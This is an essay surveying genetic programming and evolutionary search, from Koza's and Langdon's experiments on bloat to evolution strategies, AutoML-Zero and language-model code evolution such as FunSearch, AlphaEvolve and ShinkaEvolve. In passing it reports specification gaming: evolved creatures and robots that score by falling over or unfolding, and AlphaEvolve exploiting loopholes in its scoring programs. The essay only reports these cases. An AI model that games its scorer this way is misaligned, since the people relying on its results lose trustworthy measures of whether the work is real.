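| 50 | less than 0.005% |

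Nearly all the nodes in a big tree are far from its root, so nearly all random crossovers and mutations happen where they can't affect the score. The part of the program that selection can act on didn't grow with the program. Adding 1 changed the output at about 58 locations in the tree with 771 nodes, but at only about 17, or 0.032%, in the tree with 53,305 nodes.

This makes it difficult to solve harder problems with longer runs. Complicated tasks need large programs, but the larger and deeper a program gets, the less often a change to it affects its output, so each further improvement takes more evaluations. Langdon stops an evaluation once the effect of a change has died out, which cut the number of node executions by a factor of 27 to 41. This saving is possible only because most of the skipped work would have given the search no new information.

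The same problem occurs beyond Fibonacci. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon (2022) traced small changes through random formulas with 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications. Changes deep in a formula rarely affected its score, even with 1,501 test cases. In *Convergence of Program Fitness Landscapes*, Langdon (2003) found the same for programs written as lists of instructions, almost all of which were unaffected by changing one instruction.

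Deep changes may matter more in Koza's circuits. The programs on the Pentium cluster had at most 3,000 nodes, and their trees were instructions for building a circuit, so a deep change could still alter a component. Langdon's measurements don't cover that case. Some changes with no effect are also useful, since Juels and Wattenberg's hill climber needed them to get from one improvement to the next.

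### Remedies

Koza's main remedy was the automatically defined function, a subroutine that evolves along with the program that calls it. Parity shows why reuse matters. Without XOR in the function set, a program has to build it from other functions, for instance as `(AND (OR x y) (NAND x y))`. This expression uses x and y twice each, and a tree needs a separate copy for each use. Combining eight inputs this way takes 127 nodes, 64 of them terminals. A program that defines XOR once and calls it seven times needs about 22 nodes.

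Poli and colleagues collected the evidence. The figures below are "effort", the estimated thousands of evaluations needed to find a solution with 99% probability.

| Method | 5 inputs | 6 inputs | 7 inputs | 9 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GP | 6,528 | 70,176 (estimate) | none | none |
| GP with subroutines | 464 | 1,344 | 1,440 | solved, no estimate |
| Mutation only | 2,100 | none | none | none |
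| Mutation only, with subroutines | 126 | 121 | 169 | 586 |

Subroutines cut the effort 14-fold for five inputs and 52-fold for six. Koza solved versions with up to 12 inputs, but each run took so much computing that he did too few to estimate the effort. The large gains from subroutines came from a change in representation, but they don't always appear with other search methods. O'Reilly (1996), in *Investigating the Generality of Automatically Defined Functions*, combined the subroutines with simulated annealing on parity problems with three to five inputs, and found only a marginal advantage as the problems grew.

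Parity may also make subroutines look more useful than they are, because the standard function set leaves out XOR, the function the problem most needs. Poli and colleagues allowed all 16 Boolean functions of two inputs and stored each as a four-bit table of its outputs. AND, for instance, is 1000. Flipping one bit of the table changes the function's output for only one of the four input combinations, whereas replacing AND with NAND changes all four. Using these tables and a crossover that leaves parts in their original positions, they solved six-input parity with a population of 50 and an effort of about 17,000 evaluations, around 4,000 times less than the estimate for standard GP. By evaluating test cases in parallel and using several populations, they then solved versions with up to 22 inputs. Some of the improvement came from having XOR and EQ in the function set.

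Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced, is designed to get more out of each evaluation by using a program's results on individual tests, which a total score doesn't show. To choose a parent, the system puts the test cases in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first one. It then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on until one candidate is left or the cases run out.

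Suppose programs A and B pass tests 1, 2 and 3, and program C passes only test 4. By total score, C loses to both. Lexicase selection considers the tests in random order and picks C whenever test 4 comes first, a quarter of the time, so the population keeps the only program that can handle that test. For the multiplexer, each program's individual test results carry 2,048 bits, while its total score carries 11. On benchmark programming tasks, lexicase selection has usually solved more problems than tournament selection. But it can't help with a change to a program that affects none of its test results.

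As a remedy, Langdon proposes an open, sponge-like program structure, in which most of the code is close to an output that the system can test. If a system instead made changes only near the root, most of the program would never adapt. Langdon (2023) suggests keeping most mutation sites within 10 to 100 levels of the program's environment, the best range in experiments with ordinary (32-bit) floating-point numbers. Those experiments used functions chosen to lose as little information as possible, and deep changes still had no effect. The open structure is so far only a design proposal, and people would have to find useful tests for the many separate parts of a large program.

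## What has plain evolutionary search done with modern computing budgets?

Koza's machines got faster over the years, but his software and problems also changed, so his record can't isolate the effect of computing power. Later work comes closer to isolating it. Some researchers ran the 1990s method almost unchanged for far longer. Others ran evolutionary search on thousands of modern processors and used it to evolve new things. None of these systems used a language model to write new candidates.

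### A million generations

Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, ran ordinary tree GP on a single server at up to 139 billion node executions a second. By 2022 Langdon had reached the equivalent of 1.1 trillion on a 16-core computer. Koza's 1,000 Pentiums had a combined clock rate of about 350 billion cycles a second, so one computer can now be faster than the whole cluster on problems where candidate programs are quick to test.

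The 2019 runs used that speed on the sextic polynomial, which Koza had used as an example in 1992. GP gets 48 values of $x$ between −1 and 1, with the value of

$$x^6 - 2x^4 + x^2$$

at each, and has to find a formula that fits. The ingredients are $x$, 250 random constants and the four arithmetic operations. Since the target equals $(x - x^3)^2$, a tree with 15 nodes is an exact answer:

```
(MUL (SUB x (MUL x (MUL x x)))
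     (SUB x (MUL x (MUL x x))))
```

Langdon and Banzhaf let each run continue after it found a good fit, and stopped it only at a set number of generations or when the trees filled the available memory. Smaller populations left room for bigger trees and longer runs. The table summarises their results for three population sizes, with medians calculated from the individual runs.

| Population | Runs | Generations | Fitness evaluations per run | Median error | Runs within 0.01 of the target on at least 47 of 48 points |
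|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | under 10,000 | up to 40 million | 0.00007 | 10 |
| 500 | 6 | 24,000 to 112,000 | 12 to 56 million | 0.001 | 4 |
| 48 | 11 | 143,000 to 1 million | 7 to 48 million | 0.046 | 0 |

The large populations kept improving, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Each of the ten runs beat its previous best in several hundred to several thousand of its generations, and one reduced its average error to a billionth. Langdon and Banzhaf compare this with Richard Lenski's long experiment, in which bacteria were still gaining useful mutations after 70,000 generations.

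Seven of the eleven runs with the smallest populations never did noticeably better than a program that ignores $x$ and always returns about 0.077. In one of them the best score stopped improving at generation 19, though the run continued to generation 1,000,000. A constant in the middle of the range scores fairly well, with an average error of 0.046. Trees that matched more of the points appeared in the first 19 generations, but their total error was larger, so selection eliminated them.

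All three groups had broadly similar numbers of fitness evaluations, so the difference came from how the runs used them. Evolving a large population for a few thousand generations worked much better than evolving a small one for a million. Much of the extra computing also went into bloat. The largest trees had almost 400 million nodes, and scoring one on 48 points takes about 19 billion node executions, nearly four times the estimate for Koza's entire search for the 11-input multiplexer.

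Boolean problems left less room for improvement. In a typical run from Langdon's 2017 experiments on the six-input multiplexer, all 500 programs scored perfectly by generation 312. The trees kept growing toward a limit of a million nodes, but the code that affected the output stayed at around 500 nodes near the root. Over the next 500 generations, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code below a subtree whose output was constant, where changes almost never affect the program's output.

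Langdon chose these problems because they are quick to score, and wanted to study evolution itself, so the runs don't show the best that GP can do with a large computing budget. But they do show that a long run is a poor use of that budget. Ten runs with a population of 4,000 all found a good fit, and the compute used for the million-generation runs would have given better results in a hundred short runs with larger populations.

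GP has nevertheless held up best in symbolic regression, which means fitting formulas to data. SRBench, a benchmark that William La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, compared 14 symbolic regression methods with seven general machine-learning methods on 252 problems. On real data, the best symbolic methods combined a genetic search with either a separate procedure for estimating constants or a search guided by the outputs of a program's parts. A separate procedure for constants makes sense, since Langdon and Banzhaf's GP had only 250 fixed numbers and had to build any others out of arithmetic. Several genetic and deep-learning methods did about equally well at recovering known formulas from noisy data.

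### Virtual creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that could swim, crawl, jump and follow a target. Each creature's genetic description was a graph of its body parts, how they connected, and a small neural network to control each part. One section of the graph could describe several limbs. A physics simulator scored each creature, usually by how far it moved. Sims ran the search on a Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel supercomputer, with populations of about 300 for 50 to 100 generations, or at most about 30,000 creatures a run.

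Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt the system in 1999 and early 2000 with commercial physics software. A run of the same size took four to eight hours on one PC, usually a 400 MHz machine, or about one creature a second. They evolved snake-like swimmers, creatures that pushed against the water with appendages, and some that moved like a corkscrew. They often looked at a run after a few generations and continued it only if the creatures seemed interesting.

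Taylor and Massey spent much of their effort on the fitness function. When they rewarded the distance moved, many runs settled on creatures that gave one strong push and then drifted to a halt. These beat nearly everything else in the first generations, and the population then had no easy way to evolve repeated strokes. As Sims had done, they tried giving more weight to speed near the end of the test, which helped, but populations still got stuck fairly often. Other creatures started out folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass without any travelling. More careful scoring could presumably rule out each trick, but this conflicted with the aim of evolving creatures from a simple, high-level goal.

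In *Artificial Life Techniques for Generating Controllers for Physically Modelled Characters*, Taylor treats computing cost and complexity as separate obstacles, so faster machines alone might not have produced more complex creatures. Computing cost was already falling. Complexity was a problem because evolution can't start unless some creature in the random first generation scores above zero. Taylor's example is a creature that has to watch another and decide whether it is a friend or a foe, which a random creature has practically no chance of doing. Researchers can split such a task into easier steps, but Taylor calls choosing the steps "something of an art", and a bad choice can make things worse.

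Taylor thought people could probably overcome this second obstacle, for instance by letting creatures learn during their lifetimes or by evolving two populations against each other. Sims had already done the latter with pairs of creatures that competed for a cube. These are changes of method, and Taylor doubted a standard genetic algorithm would get much further by itself.

Over the next two decades, researchers didn't use better hardware mainly to test more designs. Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, list nearly 50 studies since Sims that evolved or otherwise optimised robot bodies. Sims's run tested up to 30,000 designs, and the largest run before their own tested 600,000 variants, many of which changed only the controller. They attribute the small scale to slow simulators that handled candidates one at a time. A second reason,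 according to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, is that even a small change to a body can make its old controller useless, so testing a new body usually means training a controller from scratch.

Strgar and colleagues tested 10 million designs in one run, with a population of 10,000 over 1,000 generations on four Nvidia H100 graphics processors. Their robots are flat lattices of up to 453 springs, and a small neural network controls the springs that can contract. The main difference from Sims is that the simulator is differentiable, so it can calculate how each weight in the network affects the distance travelled. Mutation changes only the body. Every new body gets a random network, which is trained with 35 steps of gradient descent, and the robot's fitness is the best distance it travels during training. The run simulated about 350 million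 four-second walks, or 44 years of walking.

Even the best designs from late generations hardly moved when their controllers had random weights. After training they walked well, and the gap between trained and untrained performance widened over the generations, so evolution was selecting bodies whose controllers were easy to train. Using mutation to tune the controllers too would have taken far more compute. A gradient step adjusts all of a network's weights at once, even when there are thousands, and 35 steps were enough.

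Some runs again evolved tricks, such as tall "leaning towers" that scored by falling over, because growing taller was easier than learning to walk. The two runs that used crossover did slightly worse than the runs with mutation alone, though two runs aren't many. The goal was still to travel as far as possible in one direction, as in many of Sims's runs. The search tried over 300 times as many designs as Sims did and added gradient training. The bodies had far more moving parts, but the behaviour was no more complicated than following a target. Strgar and colleagues built one simplified design with shape-memory springs, and it moved 0.8 body lengths in five cycles, compared with 0.6 in simulation.

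### Evolving the weights of neural networks

Evolution can also set the weights directly. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play Atari video games and control simulated robots with a modern version of the evolution strategies that Rechenberg and Schwefel developed. In reinforcement learning, the usual approach to such tasks, a system learns from rewards for its actions. Evolution strategies need only the final score. Starting from the current weights $\theta$, each round works as follows:

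1. Draw $n$ random changes $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, each with one number for every weight.
2. Play the game with each set of changed weights, $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$, and record the score $F_i$. The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes.
3. Move the weights towards the changes that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

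Here $\alpha$ sets the step size. The method has a single parent, no crossover, and a population only within each round. It is closer to Nesterov's random nudges than to Koza's GP, and the formula in step 3 estimates a gradient.

Plain evolutionary search is very easy to run in parallel. If all the processors have one another's random seeds, each can reconstruct the changes the others tried, so each needs to send only its score. Learning to make a simulated humanoid walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, so 80 times as many cores made training about 66 times as fast.

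Salimans and colleagues trained evolution strategies on 51 Atari games, using a billion frames per game, which took about an hour on 720 processors. They compared the results with published scores for A3C, a gradient-based reinforcement-learning method trained for a day on 320 million frames. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28, often by large margins. On *Kangaroo*, evolution strategies scored 11,200 points to A3C's 106, but on *Breakout* they scored 9.5 to A3C's 552. The two methods used about the same total computing despite the difference in frames, because evolution strategies skip backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that calculates gradients.

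| | Evolution strategies | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, frames per game | 1 billion | 320 million (A3C) |
| Two hardest robot tasks, data to match the gradient method's final score | 7 to 8 times as much | 1 (TRPO) |
| Four simpler robot tasks, same measure | 0.3 to 1.2 times as much | 1 (TRPO) |

This penalty is much smaller than Nesterov's worst case, which is proportional to the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of weights. Suppose a model predicts $y$ from some inputs, and someone doubles its number of weights by feeding it every input twice. The problem is no harder, and with suitably smaller steps the search behaves exactly as before.

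The comparison with reinforcement learning also favours evolution strategies. A game has no formula to differentiate, so reinforcement learning has to estimate its gradients from noisy trials too, and the noise grows with the number of actions in an episode. Gradients keep their full advantage in image recognition and text prediction, where calculating the exact gradient takes little compute.

The method still depended on human design and was unreliable without certain adjustments by the researchers. The network for Atari came from earlier work at DeepMind, and with its original design some random changes produced players that took the same action whatever was on the screen. These players all scored the same, so the search had no basis for choosing among them. Salimans and colleagues fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, which makes an untrained network more sensitive to small differences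 between images. For a similar reason, they limited each movement of some robots to ten settings.

More recently, researchers have applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report the first successful use of the method to fine-tune every weight of such a model, meaning to adjust the trained model for a particular task. They present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning, the standard method for that stage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train models to judge whether they know an answer. The score depends on comparing the model's answer with its judgment about whether it knows the answer, which fits badly with gradient training on one example at a time.

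These results are surprising if the worst case is taken literally, since a billion weights would mean a billion-fold slowdown. But the models had already learned language by gradient descent on enormous amounts of text, so fine-tuning probably needs only a fairly simple adjustment to what they can already do. That would make the search far easier than the worst case for that many weights. The results aren't evidence that evolution could have produced the models.

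### Evolving the learning algorithm

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) pursued something closer to Koza's original ambition. Working at Google, they evolved whole machine-learning programs from basic mathematical operations. Each candidate program is a list of instructions in three parts. "Setup" prepares the memory, "Predict" computes a prediction from an input, and "Learn" adjusts the memory using the right answer. The 65 available operations are roughly those of school mathematics, such as adding, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. They deliberately left out derivatives, so any use of gradients had to evolve.

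The system picks ten programs at random, copies the best and usually mutates the copy, then discards the oldest program in the population. It doesn't use crossover, because early versions of crossover didn't help. Each process has its own population and periodically exchanges programs with the others.

Good programs are very rare in this space. Even after Real and colleagues had cut the operations to those needed and fixed the number of instructions, only about one random program in $10^7$ did as well as the standard method for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. On data with curved relationships, random search found nothing. Evolution found a two-layer neural network and the backpropagation code to train it, again with a restricted list of operations.

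The main experiment removed most of these restrictions. Starting from empty programs, 10,000 processes ran for five days on the task of telling apart two kinds of small image, such as cats and ships. Each core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so at those rates the run would have covered between 9 and 43 trillion programs, including duplicates that the system recognised and didn't score again. Koza's longest run tested at most about 25 billion. The best evolved program was then compared with two standard methods on full-size images it had not seen:

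| Method | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.65% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.22% |
| Best evolved program | 84.06% |

All three had the same computing budget for tuning, including what the search had used. The evolved program also beat the other two on images from three other collections. It contained several known ideas, including adding noise to the input, scaling each gradient to a fixed length and combining the weights from all the training steps. On this evidence, plain evolution with a very large budget can rediscover useful parts of machine learning from simple ingredients, which is well beyond anything on Koza's list of software results.

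Evolution wrote the code, but that code uses gradient descent to set the weights. The best program has fewer than 20 instructions after the redundant ones are removed, but for images with 3,072 inputs its weight matrix contains 9.4 million numbers. Evolving those numbers directly would have been a far harder search.

The lead of two percentage points was also over a simple network. Convolution, which applies one small set of weights across the whole image, was already standard for image recognition, but the evolved programs could not express it. They also could not use batch normalisation, because they processed one example at a time. Evolution would have had to discover each layer of a many-layered network separately, since the language had no loops or subroutines. Real and colleagues expect better search spaces to make a large difference. They note that in architecture search, where a computer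 chooses how to arrange a network's layers, such improvements reduced the hardware needed for comparable experiments from hundreds of graphics processors to one within two years.

Moving the evolved programs to larger images also took human work. A program might calculate its learning rate, the size of its training steps, from a quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the small images but not on larger ones. People had to find such calculations, replace them with constants and tune the constants.

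### Small programs

General programming was GP's original goal, and the standard test of it is now PSB2, a set of 25 tasks from coding websites and university courses. One task is to return the middle character of a word, or the middle two if the length is even. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2021) found that published GP systems had together solved 17 of the tasks at least once. GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant built on a language model, solved 15 when it could offer up to ten alternatives. The researchers still judged GP not mature enough for working programmers because it needed many hand-labelled examples, took too long and produced bloated code.

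*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with PushGP, a GP system that evolves lists of instructions in the Push language, and the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. PushGP evolved a population of 1,000 for 1,200 generations, using mutation without crossover and choosing parents by lexicase selection on a quarter of the test cases at a time. GPT-4o received the examples, a description of the task, or both. Each system made 100 attempts at each task, and an attempt succeeded only if the program passed every test. The last two columns below total the paper's results.

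| System | Information supplied | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in over half of attempts | Successful attempts, of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushGP | 200 examples | 17 | 5 | 442 |
| GPT-4o | 200 examples | 15 | 5 | 571 |
| GPT-4o | description | 13 | 11 | 1,094 |
| GPT-4o | both | 18 | 14 | 1,349 |

PushGP's total of 17 solved tasks overstates how well it did. It solved four of them only once each in 100 runs, and its median success rate on the 17 was 14%. To have a 99% chance of solving a task with a 1% success rate, a user would need about 460 runs, or 550 million candidate programs. The total is the same as in 2021, with one task gained and another lost.

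When given only examples, the two systems performed similarly, with PushGP significantly better on seven tasks and GPT-4o on eight. PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o did not solve in any condition, though it succeeded in three runs or fewer on four of them. Many PSB2 tasks come from public websites, so GPT-4o's training data may have included solutions to them. But GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and current models would almost certainly score higher.

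PushGP used little computation. Each run tested 1.2 million programs on 50 examples at a time, or 60 million program executions, which is fewer than Koza's GP needed on average for the 11-input multiplexer. Hernandez and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would let GP use as much computation as it took to train and run the language model, but they leave this for future work. They estimate that training GPT-3, the model from which Copilot descends, took more than 100 million petaFLOPs, or $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. If running a small program once takes 1,000 operations, that would equal well over a trillion PushGP runs. This would be plenty for the tasks that PushGP now solves 1% of the time, but we can't tell whether it would be enough for the eight that it never solved. The language model also needs to be trained only once, whereas GP starts from scratch on each new task.

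## What changed when language models began to write the mutations?

Code evolution keeps the loop of genetic programming but has a large language model write the new programs. The model has learned from a vast amount of human-written code, so its changes are usually sensible edits rather than random ones.

### One round, step by step

FunSearch, a DeepMind system, is a simple example of the method. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a set of points, each a list of $n$ digits from 0 to 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Three points lie on a line if their digits add up to a multiple of three in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given $n$, and mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to $n = 6$.

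People write the scoring program and a skeleton, which starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority that breaks no rule. Only the function that assigns the priorities evolves. It begins as a function that gives every point the same priority. Each round then works as follows:

1. The system picks one island of the population and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
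2. It writes them out in order of score, as version 0 and version 1, and adds the heading of an empty version 2.
3. The language model fills in version 2.
4. The scoring program runs the skeleton with the new function and measures the cap set it builds. Programs that crash or take too long go no further.
5. The rest join the island.

Every four hours the system clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each from a good program on a surviving island.

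Koza would have recognised nearly all of this. The islands, the weighted lottery for parents and the preference for short programs all come from older evolutionary computation. Only step 3 is new:

| | Koza's GP, multiplexer | FunSearch, cap sets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4,000 random trees | one trivial function |
| Building blocks | 4 functions, 11 inputs | the Python language |
| Variation | swaps random subtrees | a model reads two programs and writes a third |
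| Does the new program run? | always | often, but not always |

A language model has learned what working code looks like, so it can write mutations in an ordinary programming language, not only in a tiny one like GP's.

In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) measured how good such changes are. Their system, CodeEvolve, used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, on three mathematical problems. When it refined strong programs, 67% to 83% of the new programs ran and 16% to 28% beat their parents. In Langdon's bloated Fibonacci trees, by contrast, 99.7% of changes didn't alter the output. "Mutation" is a loose word for what the model does, since 86% to 94% of its edits replaced at least four fifths of the parent's code. The programs didn't bloat much, as the median change added 4 to 16 lines.

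### From a million samples to a few hundred

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, the largest known at the time. The search took about a million samples from the model, and only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. FunSearch also improved a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2202 (the best upper bound is 2.756). Much of that gain depended on Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who read one of the evolved functions, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike, and restricted the search to sets with that symmetry. This was a change of representation, like those that helped GP.

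Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) introduced DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve. It evolves whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines. It also needs thousands of samples instead of millions, and it benefits from stronger models, whereas FunSearch did not. Google DeepMind (2025) says that a fast model supplies many ideas and a more powerful one supplies better ones.

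The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that it rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. They usually had it evolve programs that search for an answer rather than state one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One slow, compute-intensive call to the model can therefore start a search that goes through millions of candidates using little compute. This inner search is often some form of hill climbing.

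AlphaEvolve has familiar weaknesses. It worked best when the score varied smoothly, sometimes struggled when it didn't, and exploited loopholes in the scoring programs. Georgiev and colleagues think it is good at finding constructions that mathematicians could have reached with enough time, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

A study from May 2026 shows how cheap the method has become. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to put as many 1s as possible into a grid of 0s and 1s without the nine crossings of any three rows and three columns all being 1s. They tried 51 grid sizes, 44 of them unsolved. For 11 × 21, 11 × 22 and 12 × 22, the search reached the known upper limit, which settled the answers as 116, 121 and 132.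 Each size took at least 300 rounds and cost $15 to $30.

The other 41 results are lower bounds, and Bhan and colleagues know of no earlier explicit bounds to compare them with. The search matched the known answer for four of the seven sizes that have one, so quite a few of the 41 bounds are probably below the true value. People also designed the scoring carefully. A valid grid earned double for equalling the record and quadruple for beating it, and a second grid earned partial credit for breaking the rule less often than expected. Bhan and colleagues didn't try a simpler search with the same model.

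### Can more search replace a better model?

Assumpção and colleagues ran CodeEvolve with several models on the problem of packing 32 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of 2.93794. Each row below covers three runs.

| Model | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.93856 | 2.93957 |
| o4-mini | 2.93767 | 2.93957 |
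| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.93751 | 2.93957 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.93685 | 2.93957 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2.93145 | 2.93535 |

The weakest model, gpt-oss-20B, also reached 2.93957 when it got 50 more rounds. Each Qwen run on this problem scored about 750 programs across ten islands, so 50 rounds probably meant up to 500 more programs, a modest amount of extra search. But all the other models stopped at the same figure, so it may well be the best possible packing, and a problem that nearly every model can max out is weak evidence of how much a better model would help on harder ones.

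In two separate studies, a cheaper model needed about twice as many calls as more expensive ones. On the 26-circle packing problem, Qwen beat AlphaEvolve's result after about 900 calls, at a cost of $6, while a mix of Google's Gemini 2.5 models took about 400 calls and $35. Georgiev and colleagues found a similar ratio on a simple problem, where the cheap model beat the published record for only a few dollars. But on a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Bhan and colleagues used cheap models to design a basic program and needed stronger ones to get close to the upper limits.

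### Simple baselines

Lang, and Juels and Wattenberg, had tested genetic search against hill climbing in the 1990s. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did something similar for code evolution, using two very simple methods:

- **Independent sampling** gives the model the same prompt 2,000 times and keeps the best program.
- **Sequential sampling** asks for 20 programs, shows the model three that ran, with their scores, and asks for 20 more. It restarts after ten rounds. It picks the three at random, so a high score gives a program no advantage.

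They compared these with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI. All three used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompt with few hints, and a budget of $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The arrows show whether higher or lower is better.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
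| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of longest to shortest distance ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
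| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles ↑ | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Against ShinkaEvolve on the nine problems, independent sampling won two, tied two and lost five, while sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a second might have changed some of these results. Still, ShinkaEvolve has dozens of settings and took about ten hours per problem, while the simple methods took one to three. If the extra complexity were important, ShinkaEvolve should have won clearly.

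AlphaEvolve had more hints than the $20 searches and probably a much larger budget, which seems to matter on some problems. One example is the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592, and none of the $20 searches got near it.

The uncertainty inequality shows how much the formulation can matter. The task is to find a function that minimizes a certain quantity, and the usual approach builds the function from a few standard curves, so the search has only three numbers to choose. The previous record was 0.3523, and every method got it down to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more curves and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, every method now reached 0.3482. Reformulating the problem by hand gained about 20 times as much as searching within the old formulation.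 A restrictive formulation could also hold the search back. When they capped the radius of the circles in the packing problem at 0.1, all three methods got stuck at 2.514.

Hints in the prompt also made a difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known result, advises on where to put large and small circles, and names suitable optimisation software. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with the minimal prompt. With only six runs, a gap that large would appear by luck about one time in five even if the hints did nothing. But Georgiev and colleagues saw something similar with AlphaEvolve. On one problem they told it only that a construction of a certain size existed, and it went on to find several.

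Prompt hints written for one method don't necessarily help another. The two simple methods did slightly worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with the minimal one, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's makers had written their prompt to correct that system's mistakes.

The results were more mixed outside mathematics. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contests. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, on six of ten machine-learning competitions, but independent sampling did so on only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging step to both methods. In the last test, the systems designed procedures for answering mathematics questions with a small model. All the search methods did worse on new questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common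 answer. The search methods had scored each procedure on too few questions, so selection favoured those that had done well by chance.

### Does selection still add anything?

Someone who believes in search at scale can take these results as support for Koza. On this view, the evolutionary loop was sound but the proposals were poor, and now that the proposals are good, the loop produces new mathematics for the price of a meal. A sceptic would answer that the results come mainly from the trained model and the formulation of the problem, and that a population with selection adds little.

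Several experiments suggest that the evolutionary loop helps. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, tested three ways of choosing the program to modify. Always starting from the original program did worst. Always taking the best program so far improved results quickly and then stalled. Choosing at random, with better odds for high-scoring programs with few offspring, did best. Assumpção and colleagues found that the full CodeEvolve was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve at packing 32 circles, and that a simpler evolutionary version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it on 26. In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026), results improved when programs from different islands could mix and got worse when the system stopped grouping similar programs.

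These findings conflict less with Gideoni and colleagues than they seem to. Much of the evidence for selection comes from circle packing, where independent sampling also fell slightly short in Gideoni and colleagues' own table. The differences there are tiny, with CodeEvolve's best result on 32 circles beating AlphaEvolve's by 0.06%. Model strength may matter too, since CodeEvolve's tests used a small model and the simple baselines used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weak model may need a population of earlier programs to build on, while a strong one can often write a good program in one go. Testing this guess would take the same experiment with both kinds of model.

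Who runs the comparison also matters. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 on 26 circles in the tests by Gideoni and colleagues, but the best of its three runs with Qwen in the CodeEvolve paper reached 2.61551. Lange and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the baselines paper, but they have ties to it. Risi works at Sakana AI, Gideoni did part of the research there as an intern, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs.

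DeepMind has since run a test with much larger budgets. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary system that attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It proved nine, at a few hundred dollars each, writing the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Because that check gives unfinished proofs no partial credit, the system had another language model rank them by how plausible, clear and novel they looked, so that selection could favor the higher-ranked ones.

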